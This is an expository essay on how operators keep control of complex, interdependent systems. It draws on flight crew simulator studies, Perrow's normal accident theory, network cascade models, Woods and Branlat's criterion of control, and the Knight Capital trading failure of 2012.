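In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (2026), Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues compared crews' control modes with a separate assessment of their performance. They analysed professional airline crews in a full-flight research simulator, 12 flying a Boeing 747 and 10 flying an Airbus A330.

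The Boeing crews were finishing a long flight when a change in the wind forced them to abandon their landing. The autopilot then stopped following the commanded heading, and a bird strike disabled one engine and damaged two others, which surged and stalled until the crews reduced thrust. For the Airbus crews, the oil in one engine overheated soon after they left Amsterdam. Lightning then disrupted the thrust controls, including an automatic thrust system that failed in a way the manuals did not cover. A storm was also approaching Amsterdam, so the crews had to decide whether to return or land elsewhere.

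Two raters assigned modes to the Boeing crews for separate parts of the flight. They relied mainly on perceived time, evaluation and the basis for choosing actions, because the number of goals was hard to define in practice. The Lund pilot study had a similar problem, since some groups said they had goals but named none. Three raters developed a scheme for sorting everything a crew and its automation did into the four loops, and revised it until they fully agreed.

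Three industry experts separately rated each crew by the percentage of expected actions it carried out. There were seven such actions for managing the engines after the bird strike and eight for the second approach to landing. Woltjer and colleagues reported modes for nine of the twelve Boeing crews:

| Crew | Mode, engines | Rating | Mode, second approach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tactical | 57% | Tactical | 63% |
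| 2 | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 29% | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 63% |
| 4 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 43% | Opportunistic, partly scrambled | 0% |
| 5 | Between scrambled and opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 38% |
| 6 | Between tactical and strategic | 71% | Between strategic and tactical | 75% |
| 8 | Opportunistic | 57% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 50% |
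| 10 | Strategic, partly tactical | 57% | Strategic, then tactical | 75% |
| 11 | Opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, then strategic | 75% |
| 12 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 14% | Scrambled, partly opportunistic | 13% |

The modes and ratings broadly agree. When managing the engines, the three crews that were mainly tactical or strategic carried out 13 of their 21 expected actions (62 per cent), while the other six carried out 14 of 42 (33 per cent). On the second approach, the six crews in the higher modes carried out 30 of 48 (63 per cent), while the other three carried out 6 of 24 (25 per cent).

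Some crews clearly did not fit this pattern, though. Crew 8 managed its engines opportunistically, acting quickly with little discussion, and scored 57 per cent, the same as crew 1, which was tactical, and crew 10, which was mainly strategic. Many of the expected actions at that point were immediate responses that pilots learn by heart, so a crew could perhaps do them well without much planning. Crew 2 matched crew 1 on the second approach, although it was in a lower control mode. The scale is also coarse, since a single action changes the engine rating by 14 percentage points.

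Crew 11 managed its engines in the opportunistic mode but handled the approach in the tactical and then the strategic mode, although the two tasks largely overlapped. A mode therefore describes how a crew handles one activity, and assigning the whole crew a single mode would have hidden this difference.

The analysis of the loops showed that better-rated crews moved often between targeting, monitoring, regulating and tracking. They made a plan, acted on it, checked the result and revised the plan if necessary. In weaker crews, a decision might not lead to any action, or a pilot might notice a problem without anyone reconsidering the plan. Crew 5 discussed its engines at length but did too little about them.

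The Airbus crews showed a similar pattern. Those that returned to Amsterdam tended either to get absorbed in short-term matters, such as the engines and the descent, or to decide quickly without considering other airports. Crews that went to Brussels gathered information about the longer term early. The Amsterdam group recorded 90 planning activities and the Brussels group 23 between the first five minutes after cancelling the flight and the last five before choosing an airport. The amount of planning was a poor guide to control because much of it concerned only the next few minutes.

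The crews that chose Brussels from the start scored higher on the experts' six items for anticipation, but one of those items was for not landing at Amsterdam. Without that item, the lowest-scoring of these crews ties with the highest-scoring Amsterdam crew, at three out of five. The other three Brussels crews still score higher than any Amsterdam crew.

### How much the modes explain

Nine crews are too few to estimate precisely how strongly modes and performance are related. Woltjer and colleagues also chose these nine from twelve crews because the crews' ratings were towards the high or low end. Leaving out the middle probably makes the relationship look stronger than it would across all twelve.

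The raters' judgements are also subjective, and they were based on recordings that showed how the flight was going. A rater who sees a crew struggle may conclude that it felt short of time. Woltjer and colleagues reply that they and the industry experts worked independently and reached compatible results. This makes it less likely that one group copied the other, but the same visible successes and failures could still have influenced both. For the Airbus flights, the researchers found no clear pattern when they first plotted short-term and long-term planning. They then grouped the crews by their expert ratings and identified four strategies. That is a reasonable way to develop a hypothesis, but the hypothesis would have to be tested on other crews.

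To plot modes against ratings, Woltjer and colleagues numbered the modes from 1 for scrambled to 4 for strategic, with intermediate values such as 2.75 for a mainly tactical crew. This numbering assumes that the modes are equally far apart, which nobody has shown. The researchers accept this, describe the plot as only a visualisation, and do no statistical tests on it. The comparison of higher and lower groups above depends only on the order of the modes.

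It is harder to decide whether a mode explains performance or just describes it again. Raters call a crew scrambled because it seems to have too little time, barely evaluates its results and acts almost at random, so saying that it did badly because it was scrambled adds nothing to those observations. The expert ratings also overlap with the observations, since the expected actions on the second approach included reviewing the aircraft's condition and discussing options. A crew that evaluates more will tend to get both a higher mode and a higher rating.

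Woltjer and colleagues answer that the ratings only record whether a crew did what the experts expected, while the loops show what led to the crew's actions and what followed. This is a good defence of the loops, which can be used to trace a missed action back to a decision that nobody carried out, but a weaker defence of the modes. It is also hard to reconcile with using agreement with the ratings as evidence that the models are valid, though they say they had no other measure of performance.

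An experiment can go further by changing a possible cause and seeing whether the mode changes. In *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task*, Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues gave 16 students between 3 and 18 minutes to repair a small airline's disrupted schedule. The students rated their own mode after each attempt. They reported higher modes with 13 or 18 minutes than with 3, which supports Hollnagel's claim about time. Their ratings of mental demand and effort did not predict their modes, so mode is probably distinct from workload. The researchers had hoped that how fast the students clicked the mouse might reveal their mode in real time, but it did not predict mode either.

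However, higher modes did not reliably produce better schedules. Feigh and colleagues found a clear difference only between scrambled and opportunistic control, and suggest that some students tried to plan more carefully than the time allowed. *Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure* (Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich, 2026) reports a similar result from 37 people who played an air traffic control game over three sessions. More planning was associated with better performance when the task was complex and players felt they had mental capacity to spare, but with worse performance when they felt short of capacity.

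These results support the later view that the right mode depends on the situation. They also make the modes harder to use as a measure, because an observer cannot tell whether a tactical team has enough control without also knowing how much time and capacity it has. A shortage of time can be a result of poor control as well as a cause. Crew 12 turned towards the runway early and left itself too little time to manage its engines, while crews 1, 6 and 10 made time for themselves.

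### A calm operator in a failing network

All these methods cover one group of people and the process in front of them. In *Strategy Selection in Teams*, Paladugu, Nijveldt and colleagues (2022) set out to identify the mode of a two-person team and of each member separately, recognising that these might differ. In the gas network study, Stanton and colleagues coded each team as being in one mode for each minute. If someone had managed the northern area carefully while the four areas together drifted out of balance, a single code could not have recorded both.

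The problem is worse when the other part of the system lies outside the group. Suppose the airline's crew planner spends the afternoon of the runway closure reassigning crews for the next morning. The planner has several goals, feels unhurried, compares options and predicts their effects, so an evaluator would record strategic control. Meanwhile, the gates and taxiways are filling with aircraft that cannot move. Within an hour there may be nowhere to park the aircraft that the planner's new crews are supposed to fly. The code is correct for the planner's own task but does not reflect this risk.

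Perceived time is the weakest of these parameters. Early in the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators did not know there was an emergency. If an evaluator had asked whether they had enough time, they might well have said yes, and the evaluator would have given them a higher score for control. But they would have said yes because they lacked information, which was also why they were losing control. They would have answered differently after the blackout, when it was too late to help them respond.

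An evaluator could catch some of these cases by comparing the time operators think they have with the time actually left before a problem in a neighbouring layer reaches them. That requires monitoring the neighbouring layers and knowing how quickly their problems spread. This is fairly easy in a simulator, because the researchers script the failures and know when each will arrive. In a working control room, the evaluator may have no better view of the other layers than the operators do.

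## How tight coupling and dependence between layers undermine control

Whether the crew planner gets any warning of the jam at the gates depends on how hard it is to see which parts of the wider system affect which others, and how fast trouble spreads between them. Charles Perrow studied both factors after the accident at Three Mile Island and concluded that some systems will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them.

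### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Interactive complexity is the presence of unplanned or hidden interactions that operators cannot readily see or understand. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia article on the theory he published in 1984, lists features that go with it, such as parts packed close together, feedback loops, controls that affect one another, and instruments that show the state of the process only indirectly. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one is complex in this sense, because a fault in the later stage can affect the earlier one. Perrow calls the opposite kind of system linear.

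In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly forces the next. The steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and the only buffers are those the designers thought to include. People running a loosely coupled system can wait, change the order or find a substitute.

A system can have either property without the other:

| | Linear | Interactively complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dam: anyone can understand a failed wall, but nobody can hold back the water | Nuclear plant: failures combine in obscure ways and spread fast |
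| **Loosely coupled** | Assembly line: a fault in the middle has obvious effects, and work can wait | University: departments affect one another unpredictably, but another dean can stand in for an absent one |

Complexity makes a process harder for operators to observe and understand, and tight coupling leaves them less time to respond. Three Mile Island was both complex and tightly coupled. In Perrow's account, four failures coincided there, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them by itself. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators made matters worse by following their training, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

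Complexity is also hard to judge beforehand. SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from a Norwegian research institute, describes a blow-out at the offshore platform Snorre A. Those planning work on a well there considered the well somewhat complex but did not think the operation particularly complex or dangerous. After losing control of the well, the crew could not observe it directly and had to guess its state from vague signs, such as the absence of an expected rise in pressure.

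### Perrow's argument

Perrow's case that some accidents are unavoidable has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Any part of a system can fail, including its safeguards. In an interactively complex system, small failures will sometimes combine in a way that nobody foresaw.
2. Only people close to the process can make sense of such a combination, so a complex system must give them discretion to act on the spot.
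3. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads too fast for improvisation, so the response must be central, coordinated and planned in advance.
4. No organisation can fully supply both local discretion and central control.
5. Therefore, in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, some failures will spread before anyone can stop them.

Perrow calls the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, though he expects them to be rare. In the airport example, discretion conflicts with central control. A gate coordinator who can see that a parked aircraft is about to leave may want to ignore the duty manager's gate plan. This would be sensible for that gate, but it could disrupt the overall plan, which depends on every coordinator following instructions.

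The word "unavoidable" makes the conclusion sound stronger than it is. If a plant has one chance in 100,000 of a serious accident each year, an accident is certain eventually, but the chance of one during a forty-year working life is only about 0.04 per cent. Whether a system is too dangerous to run therefore depends on how often unforeseen combinations occur and how often operators can recover, not just on whether such combinations exist. This is why the conflict between discretion and central control matters. Perrow writes that combining the two is difficult and "perhaps impossible". SINTEF drops the "perhaps" when restating his argument, and so concludes that nobody can effectively control such a system. If combining them is merely difficult, the argument shows only that control is difficult.

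The argument also depends on there being a single organisation that could centralise its response. At the airport, the air traffic controllers, gate staff and crew planners work for different employers and none of them sees the whole system, so central control may not be possible.

### The high-reliability studies

Karlene Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began research at the University of California, Berkeley, on hazardous organisations in the mid-1980s. They chose air traffic control, electricity grids and the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers. According to *The beginnings of HRO research*, they wanted to know whether any high-risk organisations ran almost without error and, if so, how. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998) contrast their work on carriers with the idea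 that accidents in such systems are normal.

These researchers mainly dispute the premise that an organisation cannot combine discretion with central control. An aircraft carrier has a strict chain of command, yet even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. In *Management by Hierarchical Control versus Mindfulness*, Lintern and Kugler summarise the explanation given by the psychologist Karl Weick and his colleagues as tight coupling around shared values and loose coupling around the means of realising them. People who have learned the same priorities can make compatible decisions without waiting for orders.

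Perrow's answer relies on the political scientist Scott Sagan, who examined accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and found that normal accident theory explained them better. Sagan emphasised the limits of human reasoning and the interests of rival groups, which made training ineffective and kept people from learning from accidents. If he is right, organisations will often fail to maintain the shared values that Weick's solution requires. But Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the same near misses could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked.

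Leveson and colleagues' more damaging objection to the Berkeley studies is that the organisations were not tightly coupled. Engineers divided the airspace into sectors with limited connections between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert planes. The organisations' good records therefore do little to show that an organisation can combine discretion and central control where both are essential. The Berkeley researchers also chose organisations because they were successful, so they could not tell whether less successful ones followed the same practices.

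The sailor's authority is also a special case, because it allows only a change to a safer state, usually in nearly empty skies. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may avoid one hazard and create another. Leveson and colleagues mention pilots who did this and came too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Each pilot was entitled to act on the spot but lacked information about the rest of the system. This supports Perrow's argument for systems whose layers depend on one another.

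Perrow's classification of systems is much weaker. He assigns each industry to a single cell of his chart, although designs within an industry differ. Leveson and colleagues note that he calls space missions tightly coupled although spacecraft designers favour loose coupling, and that airliners have fewer accidents than his chart would suggest. In his book, Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some systems' coupling from how often they had accidents, in which case the accidents can't serve as evidence for the theory. He later cited a study of petrochemical plants by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling, and said it supported him.

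Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory covers very few accidents. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, does not count Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents, because a normal accident requires that everyone tried hard to be safe. In his view, complexity and coupling made those disasters worse but did not cause them. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves few cases for testing the claim that normal accidents are inevitable. The claim that complexity and coupling make recovery harder has better support and matters most for operators.

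### How soon a cascade outruns a response

The effect of tight coupling on recovery can be put into numbers. A cascade is a sequence in which each failure raises the load on other parts, or removes something they need, so that they fail too. Suppose that each failure causes r more on average. The first failure then leads to r others, those lead to r², and so on. For r below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

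1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

If each failure causes r more on average, the expected total from one initial failure is 2 when r = 0.5 and 10 when r = 0.9. When r = 1.1, each step is larger on average than the one before, so the expected total grows without limit. A real cascade would stop only when something lowered r or too few parts were left to fail. This model is a branching process, and *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) uses a more elaborate version to follow overloads through power grids.

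Tighter coupling tends to raise r, the average number of further failures each failure causes, because there are fewer buffers to absorb them. This matters most when r is already close to 1. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about 0.2 failures to the expected total, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 10.

Tighter coupling also shortens each step. Suppose that operators need ten minutes to respond, as the gate coordinator did without the crew program. By the time they finish, the expected number of failures is:

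| Time per step | Steps in ten minutes | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 minute | 10 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 18.5 |
| 10 seconds | 60 | 2.0 | 10.0 | about 3,300 |

If each step takes ten seconds and r = 0.9, the cascade is practically over before the operators have done anything. Operators have time to act when steps take five minutes, but they may not realise how urgent the situation is, because an average of 2.7 failures looks much like an average of 3.3, even though the first cascade will probably stop by itself and the second may not.

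Even a successful response takes time to work. If the operators lower r from 1.1 to 0.9 after ten steps, the failures already under way will cause about 23 more, for a total of about 42. Doing the same after two steps would keep the total to about 14.

These are averages, and most individual cascades are small. If the number of new failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, about 82 per cent of cascades die out without intervention even at r = 1.1. Operators who see one disturbance after another fade away can therefore reasonably but wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

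### Two networks that need each other

A fixed r cannot describe layers that depend on each other, because each round of damage changes how vulnerable the remaining parts are. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled this in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009; published in *Nature* in 2010), using two networks of equal size, such as a power grid and the computers that control it. Each power station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs that station. Each station or computer must also stay connected to the large group of linked nodes that spans its own network.

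The collapse proceeds in steps:

1. Some power stations fail at random, and the computers that need them fail too.
2. The damage cuts other stations off from the main body of the grid. They stop working, and so do their computers.
3. The computer network has a different pattern of links, so these losses isolate a different set of computers. The stations that need them stop.
4. The grid breaks up further, and the process repeats until a round causes no new losses or nothing is left.

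A randomly linked network with an average of *a* links per node keeps a main body if more than 1/*a* of its nodes survive the initial damage. Two such networks that depend on each other need more than 2.4554/*a*. With an average of four links per node, the threshold is 25 per cent for a single network and about 61 per cent for the pair. A random loss of 39 per cent is therefore enough to destroy the pair, while a single network could lose almost 75 per cent and still have a main body, though a small one near that limit.

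Suppose that 40 per cent of the nodes fail. According to Buldyrev and colleagues' equations for two interdependent networks, the share still working falls from 60 per cent to 53, 43, 39 and then 36. The losses then shrink to one or two percentage points a round until 25 per cent of the nodes are left, so an operator could easily think the system was stabilising. But the losses then grow again, and the share falls to 22, 18, 11 and finally 0. A single network would have stopped at 53 per cent. If only 35 per cent of the nodes had failed at the start, the pair would have settled with 46 per cent still working.

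The result changes abruptly because the two networks can settle only when losses in one stop causing losses in the other. Just above the threshold, they can settle with about 31 per cent of all nodes working, but just below it, they settle only once no nodes work. In a single network, the main body instead shrinks smoothly towards nothing as the initial damage approaches the threshold.

Highly connected nodes, or hubs, usually help a single network survive random failures, but they can make networks that depend on each other more vulnerable. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and it stops working when that node is cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links per node, interdependent networks were more vulnerable when links were spread less evenly among their nodes.

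The model assumes total dependence between layers, so it probably exaggerates how fragile many real systems are. In the model, no computer has a battery, no station can run for an hour without instructions, and no isolated part of the grid can supply its own customers.

### Links that carry load away

In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, a link between networks means that a node in one needs a node in the other, and nodes carry no load. Brummitt and colleagues (2012) studied links through which an overloaded network can pass load to another. At the airport, a gate's need for a crew is the first kind of link, and an agreement to send late flights to a neighbouring airport is the second.

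The researchers used a sandpile model, in which grains of sand stand for load and land on random nodes. When a node holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain along each link, which may make its neighbours topple too. A small fraction of the grains disappears as they move, so that sand does not build up forever. The main simulations had two networks of 2,000 nodes, and each node had three links within its own network. The researchers varied the share of nodes that also had a link to the other network.

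As this share rose from 0.1 per cent to about 7.5 per cent, the chance of a cascade toppling more than half of a given network fell by about 70 per cent, because the other network absorbed excess load. Beyond that point the chance rose again. More load arrived from the neighbouring network, and each added link let the system hold more load, so large cascades had more load to spread.

The best number of links between two networks depends on whose cascades one wants to reduce. Links that protected each network from its own largest cascades made the largest cascades across both networks bigger, mostly because they added load. They also made small cascades more common. When one network had three internal links per node and the other had four, the first did best with about 5 per cent of its nodes connected to the other network, and the second with about 30 per cent. Two owners who each protect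 their own grid may therefore disagree about how many links to build, and neither has much reason to consider the whole system.

Brummitt and colleagues also simulated two real power grids in the south-eastern United States, which had eight links between them. Adding eight more reduced the largest cascades in one of the grids, so these grids seem to be in the range where more links help. But the sandpile model does not follow the physical laws of electric current, so an engineer couldn't use the 7.5 per cent figure to plan a power line.

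Later work models both load and the links between systems. In *Cascading failures in interdependent systems under a flow redistribution model* (2017), a line that fails in one of two networks passes its load to both, in proportions that depend on how strongly the networks are coupled.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes an operator. Nodes fail or topple by fixed rules, and nobody disconnects a region, finds another supplier or phones a neighbour. Such actions can lower r. In the 2003 blackout, for example, cutting off some customers in time could have lowered it. But operators can also raise r, for example when an air traffic controller clears one queue by sending its aircraft to an airport that is already full.

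Perrow came to give more weight to what people can do. When many computers mishandled the date at the start of 2000, the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. He partly credited extensive repairs beforehand and people watching for trouble. He also suggested that large systems may contain unplanned alternative paths that operators discover. A model built only from the engineers' plans would miss these paths and overestimate the damage from a failure.

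A model that missed a dependency would underestimate the damage. Buldyrev and colleagues assume a known pattern of dependencies, and Brummitt and colleagues assume a known set of links. Their models therefore represent the speed and reach of a cascade much better than they represent interactive complexity, which consists largely of connections that nobody has mapped. Suppose that an airport's staff trace every connection they know of and estimate that each failure causes an average of r = 0.9 further failures, so they expect a disturbance to cause ten failures in all. If unmapped connections cause one extra failure for every five that occur, r is actually 1.1, and the expected total has no limit.

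## A criterion of control for interdependent layers

Operators who are unaware of some of the connections in their system can badly misjudge how far a disturbance will spread. In their 2010 answer to Hollnagel's two questions, Woods and Branlat included understanding those connections as part of being in control.

### The argument

*Hollnagel's test* starts from the observation that networks, sensors and automation let people gather information and act over a wider range, but also make activities more interdependent. The links that let a crew planner reassign crews in three cities also let a wrong entry in one city ground a crew in another. Links that carry commands, or data that programs act on, usually increase both reach and dependence. A read-only display of the airport's gates, however, would show the planner more without letting anyone disturb anything.

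Each shift in technology, first to automation and then to networks, also changes the joint cognitive system that does the work, so Woods and Branlat ask Hollnagel's questions again. The operator of a single closed process was in control if they could keep it near its goals. In a network, an operator can keep a process near its goals for hours and then lose control because of something that happened elsewhere. The operator's own corrections can also come back as disturbances from other layers. Woods and Branlat conclude that being in control of such a system requires the ability to navigate its interdependencies. Amplifying control means giving operators tools that track the relevant dependencies and help them anticipate how a planned action will spread. They also see supervisory control giving way to polycentric control, in which several centres with partial authority adjust to one another.

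Good local control is not enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose air traffic controllers clear a 10-minute backlog by landing aircraft faster, which creates a 12-minute backlog at the gates. The gate staff clear theirs by sending aircraft back to the taxiways, which creates a 14.4-minute backlog for the controllers. If every correction creates a backlog 1.2 times as large in the other layer, the sixth correction has to clear about 25 minutes. The backlogs grow as they would in a cascade of failures, even though nothing has failed and each group has cleared every backlog that reached it. With a ratio of 0.5, the backlogs would soon fade away. Neither group can discover the ratio by watching only its own process.

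This criterion is largely the old list of conditions applied to a wider system. An operator still needs a goal, a means of action, a model and observation, but in a network the model and the observation must extend to neighbouring layers. Those layers contain other controllers with goals of their own, so an operator also has to predict what those people and their programs will do, and often has to influence them without any authority over them.

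### Questions for an assessor

"Navigate" is a metaphor, and an assessor needs something more concrete to check. Four questions cover most of it:

| Question | What the operator must be able to do | A possible check in a simulated runway closure |
|---|---|---|
| Which dependencies matter now? | Name the links that will soon carry effects | Pause the exercise and compare the operator's list with the links that carry effects in the next half hour |
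| How would this action spread? | Predict its effects on other layers, and their effects in return | Ask for a prediction before the action, then continue the exercise |
| Who else is acting? | Know which people and programs are changing the situation | Ask who can alter the gate plan and what they are doing |
| How much response is left? | Compare the remaining responses with likely demands | Count the free gates, crews and minutes, and compare the count with the operator's estimate |

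When checking which dependencies an operator considers important, an assessor should count false alarms as well as omissions. Suppose eight dependencies will carry effects in the next half hour, and a gate coordinator lists sixteen, including six of those eight. The coordinator has found 75 per cent of the dependencies that matter, but only 38 per cent of the list matters. If the assessor counted only omissions, someone who listed every link at the airport would get a perfect score without knowing which ones matter.

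Knowing who else is acting is harder when some of the actors are programs. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, lists findings from Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Flight crews could be unsure who or what had authority over which functions, and could miss changes in the automation's configuration. Hidden couplings could also turn backups that designers had intended to be independent into a single point of failure. Because the study covered only incidents and accidents, it shows that such confusion occurs but not how common it is.

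Woods and Branlat's account of amplifying control concerns seeing and predicting, not how much capacity to respond remains. A later paper by Stephens, Woods and colleagues, *Colliding Dilemmas*, addresses that question by taking up Hollnagel's test in a study of hospital units. It argues that a unit keeps control by maintaining a margin of manoeuvre, a cushion of possible actions and spare resources. A unit that has lost this margin cannot control what happens when the next unexpected shock arrives, however well its staff understand the hospital.

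### Three patterns of failure

In a 2011 chapter, Woods and Branlat described three ways adaptive systems break down, using examples from urban firefighting. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) summarises these patterns and names a skill that offsets each. An invented fire in a block of flats can show how the patterns work.

Decompensation has two phases. At first a controller compensates for a growing disturbance, so the process stays near its goal and little seems wrong. Then the controller can't compensate any further, and performance suddenly collapses. Suppose four fire companies attend the fire, which needs one company to hold it at first and one more every ten minutes. Reinforcements take 15 minutes to arrive.

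| Minute | Companies needed | Companies idle | More needed within 15 minutes | State of the fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Held |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Held |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Held |
| 25 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Held |
| 30 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Held |
| 40 | 5 | 0 (one short) | 1 | Spreading |

The crews hold the fire for forty minutes, but the commander has to call for help by minute 25, when one company is still idle and a bystander would think the crews were winning. By the time help arrives, the fire will need two more companies. A commander who waits until the fire spreads gets help at minute 55, when holding it takes at least six companies. Counting the idle companies gives the commander far more warning than watching the fire. Woods names anticipation as the skill that offsets decompensation.

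When groups work at cross-purposes, each acts sensibly towards its own goals but makes it harder for others to meet theirs. At the fire, one crew breaks the upper windows to let out smoke while another searches the stairs. The extra air feeds the fire and drives heat towards the stairs. Either crew could have prevented this by finding out who else was acting and thinking through how the effects of its own action would spread. Woods calls this skill synchronising across roles and levels.

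Stephens and colleagues found an intensive care unit that delayed or refused patients from the emergency department until staff there had finished tests or treatments. This may have been a response to a rule that required one nurse for every intensive care patient, so it made sense for the unit, but it left the emergency department with more work. An emergency department in a similar position shifted work to other wards by moving admitted patients into their corridors without the wards' approval. Research that Stephens and colleagues cite found that critically ill patients did worse when their transfer to intensive care was delayed, while a study of the corridor patients found that they did no worse.

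The last pattern is getting stuck in outdated approaches, which happens when people keep to a plan despite new evidence against it. The fire commander sends crews inside to rescue residents, then leaves the crews there after the last resident is out and the floors have begun to weaken. The commander's knowledge of which dependencies matter is half an hour out of date. Woods's example is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Before the loss, people under pressure to meet production goals discounted signs that the system was well outside its limits. He recommends proactive learning, which means revising a model before a failure makes it necessary.

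These patterns come from case studies, and an analyst who already knows that a system failed can usually find at least one of them in the record. They are more useful as warnings when someone looks for them before a failure, as a commander does by counting idle companies.

### Hard cases

Suppose air traffic controllers fill the taxiways without noticing, and the jam clears only because fog at another city happens to delay the next twelve arrivals. The airport meets its goals for the afternoon, but the controllers were not in control, because they neither foresaw the jam nor had a way to clear it, and the same actions would have failed without the fog. An assessor could learn this in one afternoon by asking the controllers to predict the effects of their landing rate, whereas learning it from results alone would take many afternoons.

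A crew planner might have the opposite problem, with a perfect display of every dependency but no reserve crews. The planner can identify every flight that will fail but can't save any of them. This planner might count as being in control on a literal reading of "navigate", so an assessor must also ask how much the planner can still do in response. If the planner warns the gate staff in time for them to clear space, the planner and the gate staff together may still be in control of something that the planner alone is not.

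Every layer can also control its own work while nobody controls the whole. Stephens and colleagues describe "bed hiding", in which a hospital unit keeps a bed reserved before it needs one. If five units each hide two beds, ten beds stand empty while patients wait in the emergency department. Each unit has protected its own margin and would pass a test of local control. Stephens and colleagues argue that such defensive moves at best leave the hospital's total margin unchanged, and can reduce it. They allow that some defensive moves might improve the overall outcome, and propose looking for such cases. But retraining one of the five units would achieve little, because a unit that stopped hiding beds would lose out to the four that continued.

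Finally, a system may run well for years although nobody knows which dependencies matter or how a change would spread. By Woods and Branlat's criterion, nobody is in control of it. It may still be safe, because it may have plenty of slack or the disturbance that would upset it may never come. The lack of understanding starts to matter when somebody changes the system.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

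Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a fault in its automated order router cost it more than $460 million. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets.

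The router received customers' orders and split them into smaller orders for the stock exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. The change did no harm for seven years because nothing activated Power Peg.

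In late July 2012, Knight installed new code to let its customers take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which had no working counter to stop it. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

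Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building in an account that had a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, raised no alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight accumulated unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and sold short. If those positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second.

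Knight's technology staff had the authority to change the router's software while it was trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so incoming orders activated it there too, and the losses spread from one server to all eight.

Removing the latest change is often a sensible response to a fault that appears straight after it. Here, the effect of removing it depended on a link between the flag on incoming orders and the old code on the servers. The staff could remove the change, but they could not predict how the effects would spread. They could have limited the damage by disconnecting the router from the market, even without understanding the fault. The SEC found that Knight had not given them clear guidance on when to do this.

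They had much more time before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". These emails concerned the dependency that mattered, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Knight had also become stuck in an outdated approach. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems. Decompensation does not fit the case well, because no controller was masking a growing disturbance and the unwanted positions mounted from the start.

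The damage also reached other layers of the market. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10 per cent, so other investors received better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). It was the SEC's first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. An order under such a rule naturally focuses on missing safeguards, and these mattered a great deal. According to the SEC, a check of the installation by a second technician could have prevented the event. Once the router was making 1,500 trades a second, even someone who understood every dependency could have done little except stop it. The Knight case is therefore strong evidence that authority is not enough for control, but weaker evidence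 that better understanding during the event would have been enough.

### Vagueness, knowledge and thresholds

One complaint about the criterion is that it can be made to fit any outcome. An analyst can call whichever dependency mattered "relevant" after an accident, or call the operators' understanding sufficient after a success. An assessor can avoid this by recording the operators' answers before anyone knows the outcome. For example, if a coordinator predicts at 15:00 that three gates will be free at 15:30, the assessor can check at 15:30 whether the prediction was right.

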